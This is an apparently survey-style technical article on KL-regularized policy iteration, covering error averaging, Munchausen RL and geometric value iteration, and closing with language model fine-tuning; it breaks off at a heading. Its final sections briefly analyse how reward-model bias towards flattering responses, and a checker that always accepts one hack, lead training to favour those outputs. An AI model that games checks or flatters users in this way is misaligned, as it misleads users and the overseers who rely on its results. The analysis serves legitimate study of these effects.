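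Here $\mu_k$ is the discounted distribution of the states that $\pi_k$ visits, and there is no entropy bonus. This is the proximal form of the update, but we now aim for its solution, so the distance $\delta$ from the exact update no longer counts as an error.

The change also removes the need to reproduce the old logits. Sherman and colleagues point out that dual fitting has two sources of error, the old policy and the new Q-function, unless the class is closed under addition. In the proximal form, the old policy is already in $\Pi$, and keeping it incurs no penalty.

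The best argument for this view is that the algorithm estimates a new Q-function at every iteration. If a refit discards evidence that an action is good, the next Q-function supplies it again. Losing an old estimate matters only because it leaves one fewer sample for averaging out noise.

### One update for all states

The exact update solves a separate problem in each state, so the weights on the states don't affect it. With shared parameters, a change that helps in one state can hurt in another, and the weights determine the compromise.

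Sherman and colleagues' small decision process shows the conflict. Earlier theorems gave an error floor for it above ten times the horizon. From a central state, action $u$ leads to state 1 and action $b$ to state 2, both with cost 0. In state 1, $u$ has cost 1 and $b$ has cost 0, and in state 2 these costs are reversed. Both actions in the outer states lead back to the centre. The features do not distinguish between states, so the policy has a single adjustable number, the probability $\alpha$ of choosing $u$. Raising $\alpha$ by 0.1 lowers the expected cost of each visit to state 2 by 0.1 and raises that of each visit to state 1 by the same amount.

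An unrestricted policy would pay nothing. Within the class, the expected discounted cost from the centre is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\big(\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2\big).$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ this is 24.9 for $\alpha=0.5$, the best policy in the class, and 49.7 for $\alpha=0$ or 1. At $\alpha=0.5$ the exact update would push the logits of the two outer states in opposite directions, which the class cannot represent. The refitting error in units of value is therefore 0.5 for each action in both states, at every iteration and for every KL weight. This is a large error relative to the exact update, even though $\alpha=0.5$ has zero loss relative to the best policy in the class.

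The averaged update finds this policy if the KL penalty is large enough. At $\alpha=0.8$ the agent visits state 1 four times as often as state 2, so the average favours $b$ and $\alpha$ falls. Without a KL penalty, the update jumps to $\alpha=0$, where the agent visits only state 2, then to $\alpha=1$, and alternates between the two forever. In this example, a KL weight above about 0.25 makes the update converge from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. The penalty therefore helps here even when the values are exact and there are no errors to average out.

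### A condition on the class and the problem

Earlier theorems for parametric policies rely on closure conditions, which require the refitted update to stay close to the unrestricted one. A larger network does not necessarily satisfy such a condition better, as Sherman and colleagues note. Adding functions to the class also adds new policies whose updates the class must contain. They therefore drop closure and assume variational gradient dominance (VGD) instead. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected discounted reward from the starting distribution and $J^\star_\Pi$ for its largest value in the class. The condition is that, for some constants $C_\star$ and $\kappa$, every policy in $\Pi$ satisfies

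$$J^\star_\Pi-J(\pi)\ \le\ C_\star\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\langle\nabla J(\pi),\pi'-\pi\rangle+\kappa.$$

The maximum on the right is the largest first-order gain from moving towards another policy in the class. By the policy gradient theorem,

$$\langle\nabla J(\pi),\pi'-\pi\rangle=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu^\pi}\sum_a Q^\pi(s,a)\big(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big).$$

If no such move helps, $\pi$ is within $\kappa$ of the best policy in the class. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, had already studied structural conditions that rule out poor stationary points.

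The example above meets the condition with $C_\star=1$ and $\kappa=0$, because the cost is a convex function of $\alpha$. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, any class meets it with $\kappa$ equal to the horizon, so the condition is informative only if $\kappa$ is small. Both constants depend on the decision process as well as the class, so a network's architecture alone does not determine them.

If closure holds for every step size and the relevant states are adequately covered, then VGD holds with a similar error floor. With a large enough step, the exact update is nearly greedy, so a class that can approximate it contains a nearly greedy policy. Moving towards that policy gives the first-order gain that VGD requires. The three-state example shows that the converse is false.

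But Sherman and colleagues' theorem also requires the class to be convex, meaning that mixing the action probabilities of two members in every state gives another member. Convexity is different from closure under addition, which concerns logits. Suppose a log-linear policy with one weight $\theta$ has a logit gap between two actions of $\theta$ in one state and $2\theta$ in another. An equal mixture of the policies with $\theta=0$ and $\theta=2$ has gaps of about 0.80 and 1.05. The second gap is not twice the first, so the mixture lies outside the class. The theorem therefore does not cover this log-linear class, and neural policy classes are not generally convex either.

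### Distance under the current state distribution

The proof treats the update as a step on a linear approximation of $J$. The step is safe if the KL penalty outweighs the error of that approximation. Sherman and colleagues bound the error by

$$\big|J(\pi')-J(\pi)-\langle\nabla J(\pi),\pi'-\pi\rangle\big|\le\frac{H^3}{\sqrt{p_{\min}}}\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu^\pi}\big\|\pi'(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big\|_1^2,$$

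where $H$ is the horizon and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that $\pi$ gives to any action. The right-hand side weights states in the same way as the penalty in the update. The square root of the expectation is a local norm, because its weights change with the current policy. No two policies are more than 2 apart in this norm, however many states there are. Earlier analyses of gradient methods used a norm that sums over all states, so their bounds grew with the number of states.

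The factor $1/\sqrt{p_{\min}}$ appears because the current policy may rarely visit a state that the next one visits often. Suppose $\pi$ enters a second state with probability 0.01, and $\pi'$ enters it with probability 0.1 and acts differently there. The local norm gives that difference little weight, although it affects the return much more under $\pi'$. Sherman and colleagues therefore mix every policy with a small amount of uniform exploration, which keeps $p_{\min}$ away from zero. They show that the dependence on $p_{\min}$ cannot be improved in general.

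Their bound on the loss relative to the best policy in the class has a term that vanishes as the number of iterations $K$ grows, two error terms, and the floor $\kappa$. The table shows how the first three change with $K$ for a squared Euclidean penalty and a KL penalty, with the amount of exploration tuned to $K$.

| Penalty | Vanishing term | Error in the Q-estimates | Error in solving the update |
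|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | $K^{-2/3}$ | does not grow | grows as $K^{1/6}$ |
| KL | $K^{-2/7}$ | grows as $K^{4/7}$ | grows as $K^{5/14}$ |

Reducing the vanishing term tenfold takes about 32 times as many iterations with the Euclidean penalty and about 3,200 times as many with KL. Sherman and colleagues attribute the slower KL rate to their analysis, which requires a smooth penalty. The entropy's gradient becomes very steep near zero probability, so the proof requires more exploration to control it.

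The growing errors also limit how long a run can be useful. If the update is solved exactly, the KL bound is lowest at a finite $K$, and its lowest value scales as the cube root of the root-mean-square error in the Q-estimates. Lowering this minimum tenfold requires estimates a thousand times as accurate. A later calculation shows that noisy estimates do less harm than this in the three-state example, but the theorem does not show that the errors average out.

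### When the update gets stuck

VGD can fail even if the class contains an optimal policy. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) shows this with a two-state example from Bhandari and Russo. The reward is $-1$ per step for staying in the left state, $0$ for staying in the right state, and $-2$ for moving between them. The policy goes right with probability $\theta$ in both states. The agent starts on the left 60% of the time, and $\gamma=0.8$.

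Always going right is optimal, with an expected cost of 1.2, but always going left ($\theta=0$) is a local optimum with an expected cost of 5.4. Going right once and then returning to the always-left policy raises the cost from 5 to 6.8 in the left state and lowers it from 6 to 4.8 in the right state. Because the always-left policy spends nearly all its time in the left state, the averaged update weights the increase of 1.8 by 4.6 and the saving of 1.2 by only 0.4. Small steps from any $\theta$ below about 0.32 therefore move the policy towards always going left. At $\theta=0$ no first-order move helps and the loss relative to the optimal policy is 4.2, so $\kappa$ must be at least 4.2.

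Separate updates in each state would avoid this failure. The policy would first learn to go right in the right state. The value of that state would then improve enough to make moving there worthwhile, and the policy would learn to go right in the left state too. The averaged update cannot make the first change without also worsening behaviour in the left state. A neural policy that distinguishes the two states could, so the failure depends on how strongly the parameters link the policy's behaviour in one state to its behaviour in the other.

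Without VGD, exact versions of the method still converge to a stationary point, but that point may be as poor as $\theta=0$. DeWeese and Qu propose changing the gradient to measure the effect of keeping a choice for $k$ consecutive steps. Their method maintains a distribution over deterministic policies, samples one and follows it for $k$ steps before sampling again. In the example, the false optimum disappears at $k=3$. In general, the loss at any stationary point is at most $8\gamma^kg_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $g_{\max}$ is the largest cost per step. The guarantee allows any distribution over the deterministic policies in the class, but there may be far too many to enumerate, and estimating $k$-step values takes more computation as $k$ grows.

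VGD also includes an assumption about exploration. For an unrestricted class, $C_\star$ can be as large as $H$ times the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state and how often the agent starts there. If the optimal policy spends 10% of its time in a state where only 0.1% of episodes start, the ratio for that state is 100. The vanishing term in the bound contains $C_\star^2$.

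### Coupled states in offline data

The weighting problem is harder in offline reinforcement learning, where the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and cannot visit states under its current policy. Li, Zhang and Jiang call this difficulty contextual coupling in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026). They measure the learned policies against a comparator policy whose state distribution is unknown. Updating each state separately limits the loss in every state, so it works for any distribution. An update shared across states can do well on average over the data but badly under the comparator's distribution.

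Suppose two states each make up half the data, and the policy's value is 1 below the comparator's in the first and 1 above it in the second. The loss and gain cancel, so the average loss in the data is zero. If the comparator spends 80% of its time in the first state, the loss under its distribution is 0.6. This happens despite good coverage, since no state's weight has increased by more than a factor of 1.6.

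Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result for updates that use only statistics from the data distribution. They construct two one-step decision problems with the same log-linear policy class and show that, for any such update, the average regret stays above a constant in at least one of them, even with infinite data and exact Q-functions.

They obtain guarantees by returning to compatible function approximation. The update is $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+v_k/\lambda$, and the direction $v_k$ should make $v_k\cdot\nabla\log\pi_k(a\mid s)$ match the advantage $A_k(s,a)$, the Q-estimate minus its mean under $\pi_k$. Let $\mathrm{err}_k$ be the average of $A_k-v_k\cdot\nabla\log\pi_k$ under the comparator. Each step reduces the KL divergence of the comparator from the policy by the matched part of the advantage divided by $\lambda$, up to a curvature term. Summing over $K$ steps cancels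 the intermediate divergences and gives

$$\text{average regret}\ \le\ \frac{\lambda D}{K}+\frac{cB^2}{2\lambda}+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\mathrm{err}_k,$$

where $D$ is the comparator's initial divergence, $B$ bounds the size of $v_k$ and $c$ measures the curvature of the log-probabilities.

In this bound, the mismatch $\mathrm{err}_k$ is a refitting error in units of value, and $\lambda$ does not multiply it. A larger KL weight reduces the curvature term, because the algorithm adds a small change to the existing weights instead of refitting the whole sum. The errors are signed, so they can cancel when averaged across iterations. However, Li and colleagues' final theorems assume a single limit on the mismatch that holds at every iteration. For their least-squares update, the resulting error floor is proportional to the square root of that limit, as in AMPO's analysis.

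Their second update minimizes the worst average mismatch over a set of possible state–action weightings. If the data come from the comparator itself, the update amounts to imitating the comparator, and only the overall average has to match, so errors in different states can cancel. In a small experiment of this kind, the second update approached the comparator's performance, while least squares levelled off at a worse policy. The guarantee for both updates applies to a uniform mixture of all $K$ policies, so an agent using it has to store them all, although it runs only one per episode.

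### What happens to noise in the Q-estimates

Sherman and colleagues assume a limit on the mean-square error of every Q-estimate. As with AMPO, a bound based only on this limit is the same for independent noise as for a constant bias. Li and colleagues' decomposition also averages the signed critic errors over iterations, but they then bound each error separately.

The algorithm can still average noise when its proof does not. In the three-state example, let $x_k=\log\frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_k}$ be the logit gap, and let $n_k$ be independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in the estimated difference between the actions, after averaging over states. Near the best policy, the update is approximately

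$$x_{k+1}=\Big(1-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big)x_k+\frac{n_k}{\lambda}.$$

The policy settles around $\alpha=0.5$, and for large $\lambda$ the logit gap has a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt\lambda$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the noise reduces expected return by about 2 at $\lambda=1$, 0.16 at $\lambda=10$ and 0.016 at $\lambda=100$. The averaging window is about $2\lambda$ iterations. Old estimates fade even without an entropy bonus because of the shape of the objective, which makes any move away from the optimum produce Q-values that push the policy back.

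A constant bias does not average out here either. If every estimate makes $u$ look 0.2 better, averaged over states, the policy settles near $\alpha=0.6$ and incurs an extra cost of about 1, for any KL weight large enough for the iteration to converge.

In this class, the logit gap is a running sum of the state-averaged estimates. The averaging discards only differences between states that the policy cannot represent, so noise can still cancel. A similar argument applies to a neural policy near a good local optimum. A small KL-penalized step changes the weights roughly linearly in the Q-estimate, so independent errors partly cancel in the weights. This is less reliable when the network's features change substantially within the averaging window, because early noise can then alter how the network responds to later estimates. Neither Sherman and colleagues nor Li and colleagues prove a bound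 for this case.

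## The case for carrying the sum inside the value network

An algorithm can train one value network to output the running sum of Q-functions instead of storing each one, so memory use does not grow with the length of the run. The policy is then the softmax of the network's outputs and needs no training of its own.

### Dynamic policy programming

*Dynamic Policy Programming* (Azar, Gómez and Kappen, 2010) developed the idea ten years before *Leverage the Average*. It starts from a problem that penalizes KL divergence from a fixed baseline policy. Solving this problem gives a better policy, which can serve as the next baseline, so the obvious algorithm has an inner loop that solves the problem and an outer loop that updates the baseline. Dynamic policy programming (DPP) merges the loops by making one value update and one policy update per iteration.

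It keeps both results in a single function, the action preference $\psi_k(s,a)$. Without an entropy bonus, the policy $\pi_{k+1}$ is the softmax of $\psi_k/\lambda$, and the update is

$$\psi_{k+1}=r+\gamma P\,m\psi_k+(\psi_k-m\psi_k),\qquad m\psi(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\frac{\psi(s,a)}{\lambda}.$$

The first two terms are an ordinary value backup, with the soft maximum $m$ in place of the maximum. The bracket measures how far each action lies below the soft maximum of its state, and DPP carries this shortfall into the next iteration. The best action's shortfall stays near zero, while a bad action falls further behind every time. (For their proofs, Azar and colleagues replace $m$ with the average preference under the current policy, which differs from it by $\lambda$ times the policy's entropy.)

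The bound on the policy's loss depends on the norm of the average error. The error is the difference between the new preferences and the exact update, so it includes any function approximation error.

In 2019 Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya generalized the update as conservative value iteration (CVI). CVI multiplies the bracket by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\psi_{k+1}=r+\gamma P\,m\psi_k+\beta(\psi_k-m\psi_k).$$

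With $\beta=1$ this is DPP, and with $\beta=0$ it is soft Q-learning, which has an entropy bonus but no KL penalty. (CVI's soft maximum differs from $m$ by a constant.) *Robust Iterative Value Conversion* (2024) applies an update of this kind to robots with neurochip controllers, to make learning more robust to function approximation errors.

### The Munchausen derivation

Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2020), in *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning*, reached nearly the same update from a simpler idea, which is to add the scaled log-probability of the chosen action to its reward. The name refers to Baron Munchausen, who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. With the KL weight $\lambda$ and the entropy weight $\tau$, the policy $\pi_{k+1}$ is the softmax of $\psi_k/(\lambda+\tau)$, and the network learns

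$$\psi_{k+1}=r+\lambda\log\pi_{k+1}+\gamma P\pi_{k+1}\big(\psi_k-(\lambda+\tau)\log\pi_{k+1}\big)+\epsilon_{k+1}.$$

Without the term $\lambda\log\pi_{k+1}$ after the reward, this would be value iteration with an entropy bonus. No KL divergence appears in it. To find one, define a new Q-function by subtracting the log-policy again, $q_k=\psi_k-\lambda\log\pi_k$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
q_{k+1}&=\psi_{k+1}-\lambda\log\pi_{k+1}\\
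&=r+\gamma P\pi_{k+1}\big(\psi_k-(\lambda+\tau)\log\pi_{k+1}\big)+\epsilon_{k+1}\\
&=r+\gamma P\pi_{k+1}\big(q_k+\lambda\log\pi_k-\lambda\log\pi_{k+1}-\tau\log\pi_{k+1}\big)+\epsilon_{k+1}\\
&=r+\gamma P\big(\pi_{k+1}q_k-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1};\pi_k)+\tau\mathcal H(\pi_{k+1})\big)+\epsilon_{k+1}.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line inserts the update for $\psi_{k+1}$, and the bonus cancels. The third replaces $\psi_k$ with $q_k+\lambda\log\pi_k$. The last collects the two $\lambda$ terms into a KL divergence and the $\tau$ term into an entropy.

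The same substitution works for the policy. The softmax of $\psi_k/(\lambda+\tau)$ maximizes the first expression below over all distributions $p$:

$$\sum_a p(a)\psi_k(a)-(\lambda+\tau)\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)=\sum_a p(a)q_k(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p;\pi_k)+\tau\mathcal H(p).$$

The right-hand side is the objective of the KL-regularized improvement step. The algorithm therefore performs value iteration with a KL penalty and an exact greedy step, although it only computes a softmax of its current network. The penalty also appears in the evaluation step, so the sum telescopes exactly and the gap in the StaQ proofs does not arise.

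Vieillard and colleagues conclude in *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the averaging theorems, which earlier work could not apply to neural policies, hold for their deep algorithm, M-DQN. According to the paper's NeurIPS meta-review, two of the four reviewers still doubted the significance of the theory after discussion.

### Where the fitting error goes

Because $\log\pi_{k+1}$ equals $\psi_k/(\lambda+\tau)$ up to a constant in each state, the definition of $q_{k+1}$ also gives

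$$\psi_{k+1}=\beta\psi_k+q_{k+1}+\text{a constant in each state},\qquad \beta=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\tau}.$$

The network therefore still has to reproduce its own previous output, scaled by $\beta$, and add something new. An actor–critic method makes one error when it estimates $q_k$ and another when it refits the policy. Here a single regression does both jobs, so all of its error, including projection error and sampling noise, counts as evaluation error $\epsilon_{k+1}$.

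This conversion has a real benefit. The network's outputs are in units of value, so a fitting error of 0.1 counts as an evaluation error of 0.1, without the factor $\lambda+\tau$ that multiplies an actor's error in logits. Take independent fitting errors of size 0.1 with $\lambda=99.9$ and $\tau=0.1$. In the value network they contribute about 0.002 to the long-run average, compared with 0.22 in an actor's logits. (AMPO's regression has the same scaling, but it needs a separate estimate of the Q-function.)

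Zero-mean fitting noise now averages out under the same theorem as sampling noise. A persistent error does not, and the regression introduces one if the architecture cannot represent $\beta\psi_k+q_{k+1}$. For instance, a network with outputs of the form $u(s)v(a)$ cannot represent the sum $A+B$ from the earlier example, whether it is used as a value network or as a policy. The greedy step is exact for the function the network stores, but that function may differ from the intended sum.

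The data can also cause persistent errors. An actor's refit can compute a target for every action in a sampled state, but M-DQN trains only the output for the action the agent took. Once an action disappears from the replay buffer, M-DQN no longer trains its output towards the correct sum, and that output changes only through the weights it shares with other actions.

The theorem's bound is linear in the horizon only if the largest entry of $q_k$ also stays below the largest possible return, which an implementation can enforce by clipping. Otherwise the error term becomes quadratic in the horizon. The bound's vanishing term is also large at first. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between $-1$ and 1, 18 actions and $\lambda=0.03$, it is about $43{,}000/k$, which exceeds the largest possible loss, 200, for about the first 200 iterations.

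### A target that grows

Suppose there are no errors and the algorithm converges. Then $q_k$ approaches $Q^\star_\tau$, and the policy approaches the softmax of $Q^\star_\tau/\tau$. Inserting both into $\psi=q+\lambda\log\pi$ gives the network's final output,

$$\psi_\infty=\Big(1+\frac\lambda\tau\Big)Q^\star_\tau+\text{a constant in each state}.$$

The differences between actions are $(\lambda+\tau)/\tau=1/(1-\beta)$ times their true size. (The theorem in *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* has $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$ instead, because of a slip in adding two fractions, so at $\beta=0.9$ the correct factor is 10 rather than 19. The proofs in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) contain the same $1/(1-\beta)$ for a related update.)

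This factor is also the length of the averaging window, so averaging over more iterations requires the network to output larger differences. A simple example is a single state with three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0, nothing to plan for, and $\lambda=10$.

| Entropy weight $\tau$ | Averaging window, and output gap between best and worst action | Independent noise of size 1 after averaging | Fitting error equal to 0.1% of the output gap |
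|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

As $\tau$ shrinks, noise of a fixed size matters less, but a network's error often grows with the range of its outputs. If the fit is accurate to 0.1% of the range, the error at $\tau=0.1$ is already as large as the difference in value between the two best actions, and it can reverse their order if it persists. The conversion into evaluation error therefore removes the amplification only if the network's absolute error stays the same while its outputs grow.

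At $\tau=0$ the network holds the plain sum of all Q-estimates, so its outputs never settle. In this example, the worst action falls behind by another 1 at every iteration. Azar and colleagues prove that the preference for the optimal action converges to its true value, while every other preference goes to minus infinity. This limit is harmless for a table, but a network has to keep changing its weights to follow it, even after the policy has stopped changing. Tsurumine and colleagues had some success with a deep version of DPP in 2017, but on a task with few interactions, and Vieillard and colleagues point out that the function it learns naturally diverges.

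M-DQN avoids this problem by averaging less. Its published settings correspond to $\lambda=0.027$ and $\tau=0.003$, so $\beta=0.9$ and the window covers about ten copies of the network, one every 8,000 steps. It also clips $(\lambda+\tau)\log\pi$ at $-1$ before adding it to the reward. An action whose output is more than 1 below the soft maximum then carries over a shortfall of only 0.9. For an action that is 0.5 worse than the best, the shortfall settles at 1.4 instead of 5. Either value makes the action's probability negligible, so clipping hardly changes the current policy. But if the action then becomes 0.1 better than the former best, the clipped algorithm switches to it after 7 iterations and the exact one after 18. Clipping makes the agent respond faster to such changes, but it discards part of the sum that the theorem averages.

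In experiments from 2020, M-DQN beat the original DQN on 53 of 60 Atari games, with three seeds per game. Part of that gain came from a better optimizer, but in an ablation, adding the log-policy term clearly improved results over an agent with only the entropy bonus. However, adding the term changes both the averaging and the size of the policy's steps, as changing StaQ's stack size does, so the scores do not show that errors cancelled. In the later MinAtar comparison, M-DQN trailed StaQ on all five games.

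### Adjusting the KL weight to the error

A constant KL weight counts every Q-estimate equally, apart from the decay that an entropy bonus causes. Errors are often largest early in training, or arrive in bursts. Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, let the KL weight change at every iteration and prove a bound for the case without an entropy bonus. Its error term is

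$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\|\frac{1}{Z_k}\sum_{j=1}^k\frac{\epsilon_j}{\lambda_j}\Big\|_\infty,\qquad Z_k=\sum_{j=0}^k\frac1{\lambda_j}.$$

This is a weighted average, in which a large KL weight reduces the influence of a bad estimate. Suppose 90 of 100 independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other 10 have a standard deviation of 1. The plain average has a standard deviation of 0.033. If $\lambda_j$ is proportional to each error's standard deviation, the weighted average has a standard deviation of 0.011.

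A further term in the bound penalizes abrupt changes in $1/\lambda_j$, so the algorithm lets the KL weight jump up but come down only gradually:

$$\lambda_k=\max\big(c_1\|\epsilon_k\|_\infty,\;c_2\lambda_{k-1}\big),\qquad 0<c_2<1.$$

While errors stay at a steady size, $\lambda_k$ levels off and the average covers more and more iterations. When the errors become negligible, $\lambda_k$ shrinks and recent estimates dominate, which is sensible because there is little noise left to average. At $c_2=0.9$, the best setting in the maze experiments, the newest estimate then gets about 10% of the total weight. No choice of weights removes an error that is the same in every estimate.

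On small mazes with occasional large errors, geometric value iteration came close to the optimum in about 50 iterations. A constant weight of 50 took about 1,000 iterations, and a constant weight of 30 was faster but kept oscillating. The deep version of geometric value iteration was more stable than M-DQN on CartPole and Pendulum when neither used a target network (the frozen copy that normally supplies the regression targets).

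The deep version cannot measure $\epsilon_k$, so it uses the largest temporal-difference error in a batch instead. A temporal-difference error is the gap between the network's output and a target from one sampled transition. In a random environment, this gap is nonzero even for a perfect network. It also doesn't show whether an error will recur.

To avoid very large numbers, Kitamura and colleagues divide the update by the KL weight $\lambda$, so the network outputs the policy's logits rather than values. Converting these logits back to values multiplies them by $\lambda_{k+1}$, so a fitting error of size $e$ in the outputs is equivalent to an evaluation error of $\lambda_{k+1}e$. M-DQN's scaling avoids this amplification. When the rule raises $\lambda$ in response to a large error, it reduces the effect of noise in the rewards but increases the effect of a fitting error of fixed size.

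### Penalties without a logarithm

The Munchausen derivation depends on the fact that $\log\pi_{k+1}-\log\pi_k$ is the log of a ratio. Tsallis entropies replace the logarithm with a similar function, chosen by an index. An index of 1 gives the ordinary logarithm, and an index of 2 gives the sparsemax policy, which assigns zero probability to low-valued actions.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning*, combined the sparsemax policy with the ordinary log-policy bonus, and the agent learned almost nothing, even on CartPole. With sparsemax, the entropy term no longer contains a logarithm, so the terms in the third line of the derivation do not combine into a divergence. Using the matching Tsallis logarithm in the bonus fixes this. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) bases its alternative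 on the advantage, the difference between an action's value and the value of its state.

Zhu and colleagues (2023) present the Munchausen form as a way to avoid fitting a policy that the function class may not be able to represent. But their generalization of it is only approximately equivalent to a Tsallis KL penalty, because the Tsallis logarithm of a product is not the sum of the logarithms, which leaves a residual term. On CartPole, this residual was negligible at a Tsallis index of 2 but rose sharply between 4 and 5.

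The policy is no longer a softmax of a plain sum either. In one convention, the function that replaces the exponential at an index of 2 is $1+x$, and two updates multiply the policy by

$$(1+q_1)(1+q_2)=1+q_1+q_2+q_1q_2.$$

The product $q_1q_2$ favours actions that have looked good repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues prove convergence at an index of 2 when there are no errors. On about 20 Atari games, the index of 2 did much better than the ordinary logarithm on roughly ten and slightly worse on three. The theory of error averaging does not explain this improvement, because its theorems concern sums and do not cover such products.

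### Actions that cannot be listed

Each M-DQN training target contains two sums over all actions, one to normalize the log-probability of the action taken and one to average over actions in the next state. Computing these sums takes almost no compute with 18 joystick commands, but they become integrals when actions are continuous.

Kitamura and colleagues handled the continuous actions in Pendulum by dividing the torque into five levels. Doing the same for each joint of a six-joint robot would give $5^6=15{,}625$ combinations. Another option is to make the network's output quadratic in the action. The softmax policy is then a Gaussian with a known normalizer, and the sum of past value estimates is also quadratic in the action. However, a Gaussian policy can favour only one region of the action space at a time.

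An algorithm could also estimate the normalizer from sampled actions. Even if the estimate is unbiased, its logarithm is too low on average, because the logarithm is concave. Averaging over iterations does not remove this bias, and if the bias differs between states, it distorts the comparison between actions that lead to those states.

*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) contains a condition that needs no sum over actions. With an entropy bonus, the optimal value function and policy satisfy

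$$V^\star(s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}V^\star(s')-\tau\log\pi^\star(a\mid s)$$

for every single action, so an algorithm can train on whichever actions it has sampled. The KL-regularized update has a similar property. For the exact new policy, the quantity

$$q_k(s,a)+\lambda\log\pi_k(a\mid s)-(\lambda+\tau)\log\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)$$

is the same for all actions in a state, and an algorithm can compare it between two sampled actions. However, this requires a network that outputs normalized log-probabilities, which is a policy network. Any remaining difference between actions is the refitting error in units of value.

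If an action is a whole sequence, there are too many actions to list. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{500}$ sequences of 100 tokens. Treating each token as an action reduces the set to 100,000 per step, which is small enough to list. The value network would then need an accurate output for every possible next token after every prefix, and value iteration would have to pass a reward at the end of the sequence back through 100 steps. If the whole sequence remains the action, an autoregressive network, which generates one token at a time, can still compute the sequence's exact log-probability by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens. That is enough for the comparison between sampled actions, but it requires the algorithm to go back to refitting a policy at every iteration.

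## What changes in language model training

In reinforcement learning, a language model is a policy that receives a prompt $x$ and generates a response $y$. Theorists usually treat the whole response as one action, so each episode contains a single decision. This setting is called a contextual bandit, and its Q-function is the reward $r(x,y)$. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score responses.

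Because there are no later decisions to plan for, $q_k$ no longer depends on the current policy. If the reward model stays fixed during training, every iteration adds the same function to the logits.

### Adding the same reward many times

Let $\pi_0$ be the pretrained model and $\hat r=r+b$ the reward model's score, where $b$ is its error. After $K$ exact updates with KL weight $\lambda$ and no entropy bonus,

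$$\log\pi_K(y\mid x)=\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\frac K\lambda\big(r(x,y)+b(x,y)\big)+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

The sum contains $K$ copies of $\hat r$, so the average error is still $b$. The $K$ updates produce the same policy as a single update with KL weight $\lambda/K$. If the reward model overrates flattering responses by 0.1, then 100 updates at $\lambda=10$ raise their log-odds against equally good plain responses by 1, as does one update at $\lambda=0.1$. After 500 updates at $\lambda=10$, the increase is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 150.

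The final policy depends only on the ratio $K/\lambda$, so doubling both the number of iterations $K$ and the KL weight $\lambda$ leaves it unchanged. Stopping early has the same effect as using a larger KL weight.

Taking many steps still has a practical advantage, because the algorithm learns only from responses it has sampled. If the pretrained model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 responses contains a correct one only 15% of the time. Small updates gradually raise the success rate, so later groups contain more correct responses to learn from. But each update requires a refit, so taking $K$ small updates instead of one large one introduces $K$ refitting errors instead of one, without reducing the reward model's error.

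### Errors that change between iterations

Sampling noise does change between iterations, because each iteration draws new responses to estimate quantities such as the success rate on a prompt. With 16 responses and a true success rate of 50%, that estimate has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and the next group has a new, independent error. But a particular response of several hundred tokens almost never recurs, so a table with one entry per response would have almost no repeated estimates to average. Noise that affects individual responses can cancel only if the network treats similar responses alike.

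Verdicts on correctness can be noisy too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies a checker that accepts correct responses with probability TPR and incorrect ones with probability FPR, and summarizes it by Youden's index, $J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$. Both rates may drift during training. Suppose TPR is 0.9, FPR is 0.3, and the checker draws a new verdict at each update. After 100 exact updates at $\lambda=10$, a correct response leads an incorrect one by an average of 6 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The noise slows learning but is unlikely to prevent it.

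Unit tests, however, usually return the same result for the same program. A checker with these rates rejects the correct response and accepts the incorrect one in 3% of such pairs. If those results never change, the incorrect response is ahead by 10 after 100 updates.

Rad and colleagues tested the effect of $J$ by training Qwen-2.5-3B on Python programming tasks with synthetic errors added to the rewards. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory predicts that when $J$ is positive, noise changes the speed of learning but not the final accuracy. But the theory replaces each verdict with its expected value, which assumes that random errors average out.

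It also gives every incorrect response the same chance of acceptance. A checker might instead accept correct programs 90% of the time, accept one particular hack every time, and reject everything else. While the hack is rare, the overall $J$ is close to 0.9. But under exact updates, the hack's log-odds relative to the correct programs increase by $0.1/\lambda$ at every iteration, so it eventually dominates. Rad and colleagues themselves warn that rewards from AI judges can be systematically biased as well as noisy.

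Learned critics fall between these cases. PPO can treat each token as an action and train a value network, the critic, to predict the final reward from each unfinished response. That reward depends on how the current policy would continue the response, so the critic must be trained further as the policy changes, and its errors change too. If the critic cannot predict the reward for some kind of unfinished response, part of its error persists.

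### A penalty towards a fixed reference

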